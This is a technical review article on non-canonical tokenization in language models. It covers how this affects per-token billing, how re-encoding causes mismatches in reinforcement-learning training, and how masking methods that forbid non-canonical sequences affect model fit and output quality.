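Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a fixed price per token, so the bill depends on how the model splits its text. Chatzi and colleagues found that a model can write the same text with different token sequences on different runs, which they call tokenization multiplicity. Two customers can therefore pay different amounts for the same prompt and the same answer.

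In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a river in southeastern Brazil into German. Two runs produced exactly the same string, but one used 26 tokens and the other used 28 because they split "südöstlichen" (southeastern) and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token translation costs 7.7% more.

At least one of the two sequences must be non-canonical. It is usually the longer one, but an error can also produce a shorter, cheaper sequence, as with GPT-2's Th|inging.

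### Finding different tokenizations from the bill

To see how common this is, Chatzi and colleagues tested translation, spell checking and rephrasing. In these tasks a model rewrites a text, so it is likely to produce the same string more than once. They used Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters, with 100 prompts for each task and language. They ran every prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed. For spell checking, they first replaced about 10% of the lowercase letters with random ones.

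The tests covered two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and five commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All seven now have successors. The languages were English, German, French, Portuguese, Turkish and Swahili. The tests excluded non-Latin scripts because tokens there often cover at most one character, which leaves few or no alternative tokenizations.

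The services for GPT-5-mini, Gemini and Claude return the text but not the tokens. They report the number of tokens because customers pay for them. If two identical texts have different token counts, the model must have used different token sequences. GPT-5-mini customers are also charged for reasoning tokens they can't see, so Chatzi and colleagues chose the lowest reasoning setting and subtracted the reasoning tokens from the count.

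This method cannot distinguish between sequences of equal length, such as Th|ing and T|hing. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only differences in length for all seven models. A token count can also reveal a single non-canonical output if it differs from the length of the canonical sequence, but it misses non-canonical outputs of the same length.

The main measure is the share of pairs of identical outputs to the same prompt that differ in token count. This can be higher than the share of outputs with an unusual token count. If a model writes the same sentence ten times, nine times with 26 tokens and once with 28, then 9 of the 45 possible pairs differ, or 20%, although only 10% of the outputs are unusual.

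In German, every model except Gemini showed multiplicity in at least one of the three tasks, and the two open models showed it regularly in all three. Gemini produced a few non-canonical outputs (under 1%), so a larger test might have found multiplicity in Gemini too.

When a German text had tokenizations of different lengths, the longest cost up to 15% more than the shortest. The effect on the average bill is much smaller. About 18% of Qwen's German translations were non-canonical, so if each cost 7.7% more, the average price would rise by about 1.4%.

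Customers also can't easily check the token count. Chatzi and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a dishonest provider could report a longer tokenization than the model produced. Charging per character would solve both problems, but the provider's profit would then vary from token to token. Their solution is to forbid non-canonical tokens during sampling, which barely changes output quality.

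### Rates by language and task

Chatzi and colleagues could run the round-trip test directly on the open models' tokens. The table shows the percentage of non-canonical outputs, with Llama first and Qwen second. The last column is for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages.

| Language | Translation from English | Spell checking | Rephrasing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
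| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 | – |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |

In German, the rates range from about 5% for rephrasing to 29% for maths. The maths answers include step-by-step reasoning, so they are probably longer than most of the other outputs and have more chances to include a non-canonical token sequence.

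Turkish and Swahili have the highest rates in every task that included them. The same pattern appears with GPT-5-mini. For at least 7% of its Turkish and Swahili prompts, 100 runs produced at least two identical texts with different prices. (This only requires one mismatch among as many as 4,950 pairs of outputs, so it doesn't mean that 7% of customers would notice a difference.)

These results fit the idea that models make more errors in languages they have seen less of. As with rare words in the scoring studies, though, the cause could also be that the words consist of more tokens. Chatzi and colleagues don't separate these two explanations.

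Spell checking produces high rates of non-canonical output even in English, where rephrasing produces almost none. A typo changes how the encoder splits the letters around it, so a model that corrects the wrong letter but copies the neighbouring tokens could easily produce a non-canonical sequence. Another possibility is that the model leaves some typos in, and so writes strings that it rarely saw in training.

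Qwen's rate for maths is oddly low in French, at 0.6%, which is almost the same as in English. In German it is 29.4%. Qwen may have answered many of the French problems in English, but the published results don't show whether it did.

### Words that keep the same wrong split

Most outputs in the study were too short to repeat many words, so Chatzi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini translate 100 longer Wikipedia texts, of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, from English into German. They looked for words that the model first wrote with a non-canonical tokenization and checked how it tokenized them when they came up again, up to ten times.

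In 88% of cases, every later occurrence had the same non-canonical tokenization. In 10%, the model switched to the canonical one and stayed with it, and in 2% it used a mixture.

This suggests that models copy the tokens of a word from earlier in their own output, as Cao and Rimell's scoring results would predict.

Another possible explanation is that some words, such as "Hypnopaturist", have a low canonical share wherever they appear. A model would keep splitting such a word the same way without copying anything. The small share of mixtures doesn't rule this out, partly because a word that recurs only once can't produce a mixture. A better test would compare these words with the same words in outputs where the first occurrence was canonical.

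In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini translates the same article on Russian naval ranks twice, splitting "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers) non-canonically throughout one translation and canonically throughout the other. If the model had preferred one tokenization, both translations should have used it, so the example favours copying, though it involves only one word.

Copying also makes prices vary more in long texts. Suppose a word occurs ten times, and its non-canonical form uses one extra token. If each occurrence independently had a 10% chance of being non-canonical, a text would contain one extra token on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the model instead chose one form at the start, with the same 10% chance, and kept it, the average would still be one, but the standard deviation would be 3. Most customers would then pay nothing extra, and one in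 ten would pay for ten extra tokens.

### Training on tokens the model didn't choose

Non-canonical output can also cause a problem when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program scores them, for instance by checking the result of a sum. The trainer then makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. In its simplest form, the update for one answer is

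$$A \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_t$ is the token the model sampled at step $t$, and π is the model's probability for that token. The advantage $A$ is positive if the answer scored better than the others and negative if it scored worse.

If the software stores only the text of an answer, the trainer has to encode it again, which gives different tokens if the original sequence was non-canonical. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an engineering report about the training framework Miles, gives the example of a model that writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo". Encoding the text again gives the single token "Hello", which the model never sampled.

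An example with invented probabilities illustrates how this affects the update. Suppose the model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.30 and "Hel" 0.002, and gives "lo" 0.90 after "Hel". It samples Hel|lo, and the answer gets an advantage of 1. The table shows the change in each pre-softmax score, before multiplying by the learning rate, if the scores are treated as independent parameters.

| Score | Update on the sampled Hel\|lo | Update on the re-encoded "Hello" |
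|---|---|---|
| "Hello" as first token | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| "Hel" as first token | +0.998 | −0.002 |
| "lo" after "Hel" | +0.10 | 0 |

The first two rows have opposite signs. The model produced "Hel" and got a good score, but the trainer that re-encodes the text makes "Hel" slightly less likely. The update still has some use because it makes the text "Hello" more likely, but it differs from the update the formula gives.

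Trainers often correct for small differences between the model that wrote an answer and the model they are updating. They multiply the update for each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* pointed out that this doesn't help here. The sampling software recorded probabilities for "Hel" and "lo" but none for "Hello", so the ratio has nothing to compare. (vLLM is widely used software for running language models.)

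The problem is most common with agents, models that call tools such as a calculator or a file system. Agent software usually stores the conversation as text and encodes all of it again before each new turn. LMSYS also reports that with this setup, even if the trainer has the right tokens for the latest answer, it may compute their probabilities using a version of the earlier conversation that differs from the one the model saw.

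### How often re-encoding changes the tokens

The vLLM and LMSYS posts warn that such mismatches can make training unstable, but don't measure how often the mismatches occur. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts from four models and compared the tokens with the canonical sequence for the same text. The tasks were three-digit addition and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English. The table shows how many of the 2,048 answers in each setting had different tokens after re-encoding.

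| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 83 | 106 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The highest rate was 5.2%, and most were far below 1%. Affected answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of the tokens in any setting.

The tokens differed in 274 places. In 201 of them, the encoder merged tokens that the model had written separately. In 65, it moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens, as in vLLM's example of H|AVING and HAV|ING. In the other 8, it used more tokens than the model had.

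The table is also consistent with the view that larger models make fewer errors, though the numbers are small. Across the three settings, 12 answers changed for the smaller Qwen3 model and 1 for the larger. The two models come from the same family, and all answers to a given task had the same length limit.

These rates are probably lower than those in many real training runs, because the answers were in English and had at most 200 tokens. Dong and Qin also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, and these will include many non-canonical ones.

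Agents can also write much more text. LMSYS says a software task typically takes 30 to 50 turns. At the highest rate in the audit, 0.08%, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens would produce about 16 tokens that re-encoding changes.

### What the changes do to training

Dong and Qin tested how sensitive training is to such changes by splitting some tokens on purpose. They computed one update from a batch of eight answers as the model wrote them and another from the same answers after the splits. They compared the distance between these two updates with the distance between updates from two different batches.

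For Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition, splitting one random token in each answer, or about one token in 25, moved the update 0.56 times as far as changing the batch did. Splitting the first token that could be split moved it 0.72 times as far, and splitting the last one moved it 0.43 times as far. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over many updates.

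That is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the text. But even the lowest share of split tokens in these tests, 3%, is almost 40 times the highest share the audit found. The tests also split tokens, while real re-encoding mostly merges them.

Dong and Qin then trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. One model in each pair used the tokens as sampled, and the other used the same answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the tokens as sampled finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true advantage could be zero.

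Dong and Qin's registered plan was to drop any pair in which the model with the original tokens ended below 10% accuracy. This removed two pairs and raised the advantage to 2.9 points, with an interval above zero. But the rule favours the original tokens because it removes pairs in which that model did badly. Dong and Qin base their conclusion on all 18 pairs. Random variation was also large. The gap in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points when both models in a pair used the original tokens and only the order of the data differed.

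It isn't clear that re-encoding harms training at realistic rates. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) says it causes sudden jumps in the loss when developers start training agents with tools, but gives no measurements. Other errors in the same software could be responsible. For example, a program may read a tool call and write it back with extra spaces, or remove the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which software rewrote a tool call, and the text itself changed in all nine. These errors would occur even if models wrote only canonical sequences.

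### Keeping the original tokens

The remedy is to store the token ids, the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary, and never to re-encode what the model wrote. Hugging Face describes the procedure for an agent:

1. Add the ids of the model's tokens to a running list as soon as it samples them.
2. Decode a copy to see whether the model has called a tool.
3. Run the tool, encode only its reply, and add those ids to the list.
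4. Let the model continue from the list.
5. Train on the list, counting only the tokens that the model sampled.

If the model writes "hello" as the two tokens he|llo, both stay in the token list, although the encoder would produce the single token "hello". Special tokens keep the model's text and a tool's reply from merging, as they do between chat turns.

The third step needs some care because a chat format may change earlier parts of the conversation when the software adds a tool's reply. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and found this problem only in Qwen3, where changing one line fixes it.

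Other training systems also preserve token ids. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes them through the whole training process, and *Polar* (2026) copies them from the responses of the software that runs the model. That software must return the ids, but many interfaces returned only text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has been able to return the ids of both the prompt and the answer.

Software must use the same token ids when it runs a model and when it trains it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) considers software that re-encodes the conversation before the model's next turn, so the model writes its next answer after the re-encoded tokens. If the trainer then restores the original ids, it scores that answer in a context the model never saw.

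Developers can't always keep the original tokens in the model's input, because some agents replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last such replacement as a prompt and training only on what the model wrote after it.

Token ids are also useful outside training, because re-encoding a stored transcript loses the steps the model took. For example, the tiny addition model that wrote 5|2|1 would seem to have produced 521 in one step.

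### Could training reinforce non-canonical forms?

A trainer that keeps the original ids rewards whatever tokens the model used, so a single update can reinforce a non-canonical form. In the example above, the update makes "Hel" more likely as a first token and "lo" more likely after it.

Over many updates, the effect on each form depends on how common it already is. In the simplest version of the method, a token's score changes on average by its probability multiplied by its average advantage. If answers that start with "Hello" and answers that start with Hel|lo do equally well, with an average advantage of 1, the score of "Hello" rises by an average of 0.30 and that of "Hel" by only 0.002, which increases the canonical form's lead.

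The same arithmetic can make the canonical form even less likely when it is already the less common one. Gemma is slightly more likely to produce tongue|less than the canonical tong|uel|ess, so rewarding answers that contain the word could widen this gap. Re-encoding would have the opposite effect, because it gives every reward to the canonical tokens. Keeping the original ids makes the update correct but removes this pressure towards canonical output.

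A non-canonical form could also spread if it led to better answers. Models do better on some tasks when the input is split into unusual tokens, as Zheng and colleagues found for arithmetic with regrouped digits. If writing a number in smaller tokens helped a model get the sum right, reinforcement learning would favour those tokens even if they were rare at first.

Models can learn non-canonical forms from training. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* compares a small model pretrained on canonical text with one pretrained on randomly tokenized text. On heavily retokenized text, the canonically trained model had a perplexity of 475 and the randomly trained model had 30. On canonical text, their perplexities were 30 and 53, respectively. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce non-canonical output more often. Their fine-tuning works with ordinary prompts and makes the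 model more expensive to run.

In both cases, the researchers set out to teach non-canonical sequences. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether a model trained on its own samples starts to write more of them. Dong and Qin's experiment can't show this, because they compared only the final accuracy and sampled all the answers before training. A model can only reinforce its own tendencies if it keeps writing new answers during training.

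## What happens when non-canonical sequences are forbidden

Software can prevent non-canonical sequences without retraining the model. It can generate complete outputs and discard the non-canonical ones, which amounts to global conditioning, or block individual tokens during generation, which is local conditioning. Both methods return only canonical sequences, but with different probabilities.

### Global conditioning

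Global conditioning gives every non-canonical sequence a probability of zero and divides the probability of every canonical sequence by Z, the canonicality rate:

$$g(\delta) = \begin{cases} p(\delta)/Z & \text{if } \delta \text{ is canonical} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If Z is 0.5, every canonical sequence becomes twice as likely, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two stays the same. Vieira and colleagues point out that g is the only distribution over canonical sequences that preserves all these ratios.

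They also prove that g fits the training data better than the original model p does. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode a text with the model instead of with the true distribution p*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{\delta} p^*(\delta) \log_2 \frac{p^*(\delta)}{p(\delta)}$$

The proof assumes that p* contains only canonical sequences. Every sequence that counts in the sum then has g(δ) = p(δ)/Z, so replacing p with g adds log₂ Z to each logarithm. The factors p*(δ) add up to one, so the whole sum also changes by log₂ Z:

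$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, g) = -\log_2 Z$$

Z, the share of the model's outputs that are canonical, can't exceed 1, so the fit never gets worse. The gain is 1 bit if Z is 0.5 and 0.15 bits if Z is 0.9. It doesn't depend on the text or on how good the model is in other ways.

The simplest way to sample from g is to generate an output, run the round-trip test, and start again if the output fails. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B at the rate in the sampling studies, and becomes too slow when Z is very small. Sampling from g one token at a time requires computing, for each possible next token, the probability that the model will finish canonically, which is a sum over infinitely many continuations.

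### Local conditioning

Local conditioning avoids this sum by considering only the next token at each step. It applies the same mask used to estimate Z, blocking every token that would break canonicality and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A single attempt is enough to produce a canonical sequence, but the relative probabilities of canonical sequences change, which Vieira and colleagues call warping.

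Suppose a model starts half of its outputs with token A and half with token B. Half of the probability after A is on non-canonical continuations, while every continuation after B is canonical.

| Output | Original model | Global conditioning | Local conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, canonical continuation | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, non-canonical continuation | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, canonical continuation | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

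Z is 3/4 here, so global conditioning divides the probabilities of the two canonical rows by 3/4, and A starts a third of the outputs. Local conditioning excludes the non-canonical continuations only after A has been drawn. It moves their probability to the canonical continuations of A, so A still starts half of the outputs.

Local conditioning divides a canonical sequence's probability by w(δ), the same weight whose average over masked samples is Z. The weight is 0.5 for sequences that start with A, whose probability doubles, and 1 for those that start with B. Since no weight exceeds 1, no canonical sequence becomes less likely. Chatzi and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues proved independently that local conditioning can therefore only improve the fit to canonical data. The average gain is

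$$-\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p^*}\left[\log_2 w(\delta)\right]$$

In the example, local conditioning saves one bit on each text that starts with A and nothing on the others. Global conditioning saves 0.415 bits on every text. Local conditioning therefore fits better if more than 41.5% of real texts start with A.

Training adjusts the prediction at every position, so a model could easily learn that half of all texts start with the token A and still assign some probability to non-canonical tokens after A. Local conditioning then removes those tokens without changing the probability of A, while global conditioning makes A too rare. Vieira and colleagues still regard global conditioning as the correct method in principle, because it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of canonical sequences.

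Software can also move from local towards global conditioning by generating several outputs with the mask and choosing one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, A starts 42% of the chosen outputs when the software generates two for each choice, and this share approaches a third as it generates more.

### How to check a pair of tokens

For BPE without pre-tokenization, the mask only has to check whether the last token and the candidate form a canonical pair. Decoding and re-encoding the two tokens would answer this, but Vieira and colleagues give a faster algorithm that looks only at merges near the border:

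1. List the left token and the pieces at its right edge that merges combined to build it. For "ta", these are "ta" and "a".
2. List the right token and the pieces at its left edge. For "able", these are "able", "ab" and "a".
3. For each combination of a left and a right piece, look for a merge rule that joins them.
4. Compare the rank of that rule with the merges that built the two pieces into larger ones. The pair is non-canonical if the rule across the border comes earlier than both.

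A whole token has no such competing merge, so any rule that joins two whole tokens makes the pair non-canonical. If the same rule could apply in two overlapping places, the encoder uses the one further left, and the algorithm breaks ties the same way. With the toy merge list, it gives these results:

| Pair | Rule across the border | Competing merge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|le | ab + le (3) | none | non-canonical |
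| ta\|b | a + b (2) | t + a (4) | non-canonical |
| t\|able | t + a (4) | a + b (2) | canonical |
| ta\|le | none | – | canonical |

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion possible pairs. Vieira and colleagues report that nearly all of these pairs are canonical. A table of every permitted pair would be impractically large, so their software checks pairs as needed, for the whole vocabulary at once.

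Blocking a token as soon as it makes a sequence non-canonical is justified only if no later token could make the sequence canonical again. Chatzi and colleagues prove that none can for BPE, Unigram and WordPiece. Vieira and colleagues contradict this, writing that with longest-match tokenizers such as WordPiece, a canonical sequence can have a non-canonical beginning. Chatzi and colleagues' proof looks right, because a longer token that matches at some point in a text still matches there when more text follows.

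Pre-tokenization can break the rule, though, as with GPT-2's line breaks. When a text has "Hi,", two line breaks and then "I", the canonical sequence has a separate token for each line break. A strict mask would block the second of these tokens before the model reaches the "I". If the model instead wrote a single token for both breaks, the mask would block the "I", so the model could never write this text. Vieira and colleagues avoid this with their list of pairs that the mask always allows. Chatzi and colleagues prove their result only for pre-tokenization that doesn't break the rule.

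### The Gumbel-Max sampler

Even a fast check takes time if the software runs it on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Chatzi and colleagues avoid most of the checks with the Gumbel-Max trick, a way to sample by adding random noise and taking the largest value. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Compute the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Draw a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and add it to the logarithm.
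3. Rank the tokens by this sum.
4. Check whether the top token keeps the sequence canonical. If not, move down the ranking until one does.
5. Add that token to the output and repeat.

Without step 4, the top token is an ordinary sample from the model. Each permitted token ranks first among the permitted ones with exactly the probability it would have after masking and rescaling, so the sampler with step 4 gives the same distribution as the full mask.

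For example, suppose the toy model has written "ta" and three tokens could come next. The probabilities and noise are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Logarithm | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| le | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| l | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.10 | −1.20 |

The most likely token is "b", but ta|b is non-canonical, so the sampler picks "le" instead and writes "tale". Over many draws, it picks "le" 75% of the time and "l" 25%.

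The average number of checks is at most one divided by the total probability of the permitted tokens. That limit is 2.5 here, but the true average is lower, at 1.6, because the sampler never checks the same token twice. If permitted tokens have 99% of the probability, the average is at most about 1.01.

In tests by Chatzi and colleagues, standard generation took 18 to 22 milliseconds per token and canonical generation took 18 to 23. But the sampler doesn't compute the total probability of the permitted tokens, so researchers who want to estimate Z or correct for warping still need the full mask.

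### How much the fit improves

Vieira and colleagues measured log-loss on the test sets of the Penn Treebank and WikiText. The table shows average bits per text, so lower is better.

| Model | Treebank: standard | Local | Global | WikiText: standard | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 194.5 | 193.1 | 334.1 | 333.2 | 332.2 |
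| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 188.9 | 188.2 | 320.8 | 319.1 | 319.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 171.1 | 169.7 | 286.7 | 284.4 | 285.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 165.0 | 165.0 | 164.2 | 264.6 | 262.0 | 263.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

All the gains are about 1% or less. Vieira and colleagues call them statistically significant, but the proofs already guarantee that neither method can make any canonical text less likely, so the experiment can only measure the size of the gains. The gains also don't favour any explanation of why models write non-canonical tokens, because masking would help any model that gives these tokens some probability.

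Global conditioning does better for all six models on the Treebank, and local conditioning does better for five of the six on WikiText. Local conditioning saves bits only where the model would have put probability on a forbidden token, and WikiText's markup probably has many more such places than the short Treebank sentences do.

Global conditioning rejects long outputs more often than short ones and redistributes the probability of the rejected outputs among the rest. Outputs generated this way without a prompt would therefore be shorter on average, and would presumably include less code and less text in unusual scripts.

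### Training with the mask in place

A mask added after training can't change what the model has learned, so Vieira and colleagues also built the mask into the output layer of GPT-2 small and medium and continued training. In ordinary training, a model has to learn which token pairs to avoid. The mask makes this unnecessary, so the parameters used for it could in theory learn something else about the text.

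They fine-tuned each model with and without the mask on the Treebank training set, and separately on 50,000 WikiText passages. The training objective combined log-loss with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They tried four penalty strengths, and the table shows results for the weakest. The last column shows how much the local mask reduced log-loss before fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Fine-tuned without mask | Fine-tuned with mask | Saving after fine-tuning | Saving before |
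|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Treebank | 143.7 | 143.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, Treebank | 128.6 | 128.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText | 331.7 | 331.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, WikiText | 293.9 | 293.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the mask improved results by at most another 0.3 bits. With the strongest penalty, GPT-2 medium did 0.1 bits worse on WikiText with the mask than without it. These results give little sign that avoiding non-canonical tokens took up much of the models' capacity, though a short fine-tuning run may be too short for the models to use any freed capacity. Vieira and colleagues suggest that training from scratch with the mask might help more.

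The results also give some support to the explanation based on finite data, at least for one kind of text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small lost 2.2 bits per WikiText passage to forbidden tokens. Once it had trained on more canonical text of the same kind, the mask no longer gave a measurable advantage. This suggests that the model had lost these bits mainly because the markup was unfamiliar, and that it could learn the canonical tokens from a modest number of examples. The comparison is indirect because it uses two separately trained models. Applying the mask to the model trained without it would show directly how much forbidden probability was left. Vieira and colleagues also don't report whether fine-tuning raised Z, so the models may still make many errors when they write freely.

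Training a model from scratch with the mask would also test the LessWrong commenter's view that models build words from parts by default and that training suppresses this. The mask removes forbidden tokens before the loss is computed, so training never directly lowers their scores. Researchers could then turn the mask off, generate text, and measure how often the model splits words without having been trained not to.

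### A better fit to tokens can be a worse fit to text

The proofs that canonical generation fits the true distribution better apply to token sequences. Chatzi and colleagues point out that it may not bring the distribution of texts any closer to the true one. Standard sampling can produce the same text through several token sequences, so the text's probability is the sum of theirs, while canonical generation keeps only one of those sequences.

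Suppose half of all real texts are "table" and half are "tale", whose canonical sequences are t|able and ta|le. A model writes t|able with probability 0.25, ta|b|le with 0.25, and ta|le with 0.50. It assigns a quarter of its probability to a sequence that never occurs in training, yet it still produces each text half the time, matching the real distribution.

| | Standard | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
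| Probability of "table" | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Probability of "tale" | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| KL divergence, token sequences | 0.50 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.21 bits |
| KL divergence, texts | 0 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.21 bits |

Both methods fit the token sequences better than the original model does, but they fit the texts worse. Local conditioning fits the texts worst because its mask can change which word the model writes. For example, once the model has written "ta", the mask blocks "b", so what would have been "table" becomes "tale".

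For global conditioning, the effect on any text σ follows from the definitions of Z and the canonical share:

$$\frac{g(\tau(\sigma))}{p(\sigma)} = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{p(\tau(\sigma))}{p(\sigma)}$$

The second fraction on the right is the text's canonical share, and Z is the average canonical share of the texts that the model generates. Global conditioning therefore makes texts with an above-average canonical share more likely and those below the average less likely. The start of the Robert Boulter article has a canonical share of at most 2.7% under GPT-2. With a Z of about 0.27, global conditioning would make this passage, taken as a complete output, about ten times less likely.

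This also affects how to interpret the log-loss results, because the standard model's loss there counts only the probability of the canonical sequence. Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap for GPT-2 small on Wikipedia at 0.005 bits per character, which comes to about 1.5 bits for a WikiText passage of average length (295 characters). Counting all tokenizations would therefore lower the standard model's loss from 369.2 to about 367.7 bits. The advantage of local conditioning would then shrink from 2.2 to 0.7 bits, and that of global conditioning from 1.9 to 0.4.

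On the Treebank, the same calculation with Chirkova and colleagues' figure for news lowers the standard loss by about 0.3 bits, which eliminates the advantage of local conditioning. Global conditioning still has an advantage of about 1.6 bits, because short news sentences have a much higher canonical share than the model's average output. These estimates are rough because they used a different collection of news, and their samples can miss some non-canonical probability. If so, the real advantages are even smaller.

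### Output quality

Chatzi and colleagues tested whether canonical generation changes text quality. They ran standard and canonical generation with the same random noise, so the two outputs were identical until standard generation chose a forbidden token. From that point, they generated ten continuations with each method and scored the results, so the scores cover only outputs where the two methods differ.

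A neural network rated the translations. For spell checking, the score was one minus the normalised edit distance from the text without typos. For rephrasing, it was how close the meaning stayed to the original, as measured by another model, and for the maths problems it was accuracy. The results for German were:

| Task | Llama: standard | Llama: canonical | Qwen: standard | Qwen: canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
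| Translation | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell checking | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Maths problems | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Chatzi and colleagues call the two methods comparable, and most differences are about the size of the reported margins of error or smaller. The clearest exception is Llama's score on Portuguese spell checking, which fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

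However, across both models and all languages and tasks, canonical generation scored lower in 28 of the 44 comparisons, the same in 14 and higher in 2. This imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for some overlap between the comparisons. The loss in quality seems to be real but small. Only 18% of Qwen's German translations were non-canonical, so a loss of 0.02 on those lowers the average over all translations by less than 0.004.

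Chatzi and colleagues attribute the loss to a general problem with constrained generation, which sometimes forces a model to produce an unlikely sequence. For example, if GPT-2 has written "normal" and would continue with "ized", the mask blocks "ized" because the canonical form of "normalized" is a single token. The software can't go back and replace "normal" with that token, so the model has to continue with something else, even if "normalized" was the best word.

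Starting again would avoid this problem and take little extra computation for short outputs. If every prompt had the average error rate, Qwen would need about 1.2 attempts per German translation and 1.8 per Turkish one. Neither Chatzi and colleagues nor Vieira and colleagues tested the quality of text from global conditioning, though Chatzi and colleagues suggest exploring alternatives to token-by-token masking.

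Blocking the forbidden tokens did not improve the quality scores, which suggests that these tokens often spell a suitable word and only split it in an unusual way. If models produced them mainly when the text was becoming incoherent, blocking them should have improved it. Both explanations from the LessWrong discussion, a tendency to build words from parts and a failure to learn the canonical tokens fully, are compatible with this result.

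### Is the non-canonical probability wasted?

Vieira and colleagues call the probability that models assign to non-canonical sequences a misallocation. In their abstract, they describe it as "erroneous", because these sequences never appear in the training data, and "wasteful", because it takes probability away from plausible outputs. This claim is hard to dispute for token sequences when all the training text is canonical.

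A model that writes ta|b|le has still written "table", so calling the probability of non-canonical sequences "wasteful" is too strong for text. Forbidding these sequences improves the output only if their probability moves to better texts, and neither method guarantees that.

Geh and colleagues got slightly better benchmark scores by counting non-canonical sequences when scoring a model's answers, and Zheng and colleagues improved Llama's arithmetic by regrouping the digits in its input. A mask on the output would not change how the prompt is tokenized, so a user could block non-canonical output and still regroup the digits in a question.

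The tiny addition model that writes 521 as 5|2|1 is the clearest case where a mask would remove something useful, since the model can't do the sums with canonical tokens. But its developer trained it to write numbers digit by digit, and nobody has shown that a large model depends on non-canonical output in the same way.

Vieira and colleagues also mention that forbidding non-canonical sequences may make rare or unconventional spellings less likely, because their probability may be spread over several tokenizations. Gemma puts only 0.04% of the probability of "Hypnopaturist" on its canonical sequence. If Z were 0.5 and the word were the whole output, global conditioning would make it about 1,250 times less likely. Losing an invented word hardly matters, but real names and technical terms can also have low canonical shares. Vieira and colleagues didn't evaluate the quality of generated text,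 and Chatzi and colleagues' tasks weren't designed to test rare words.
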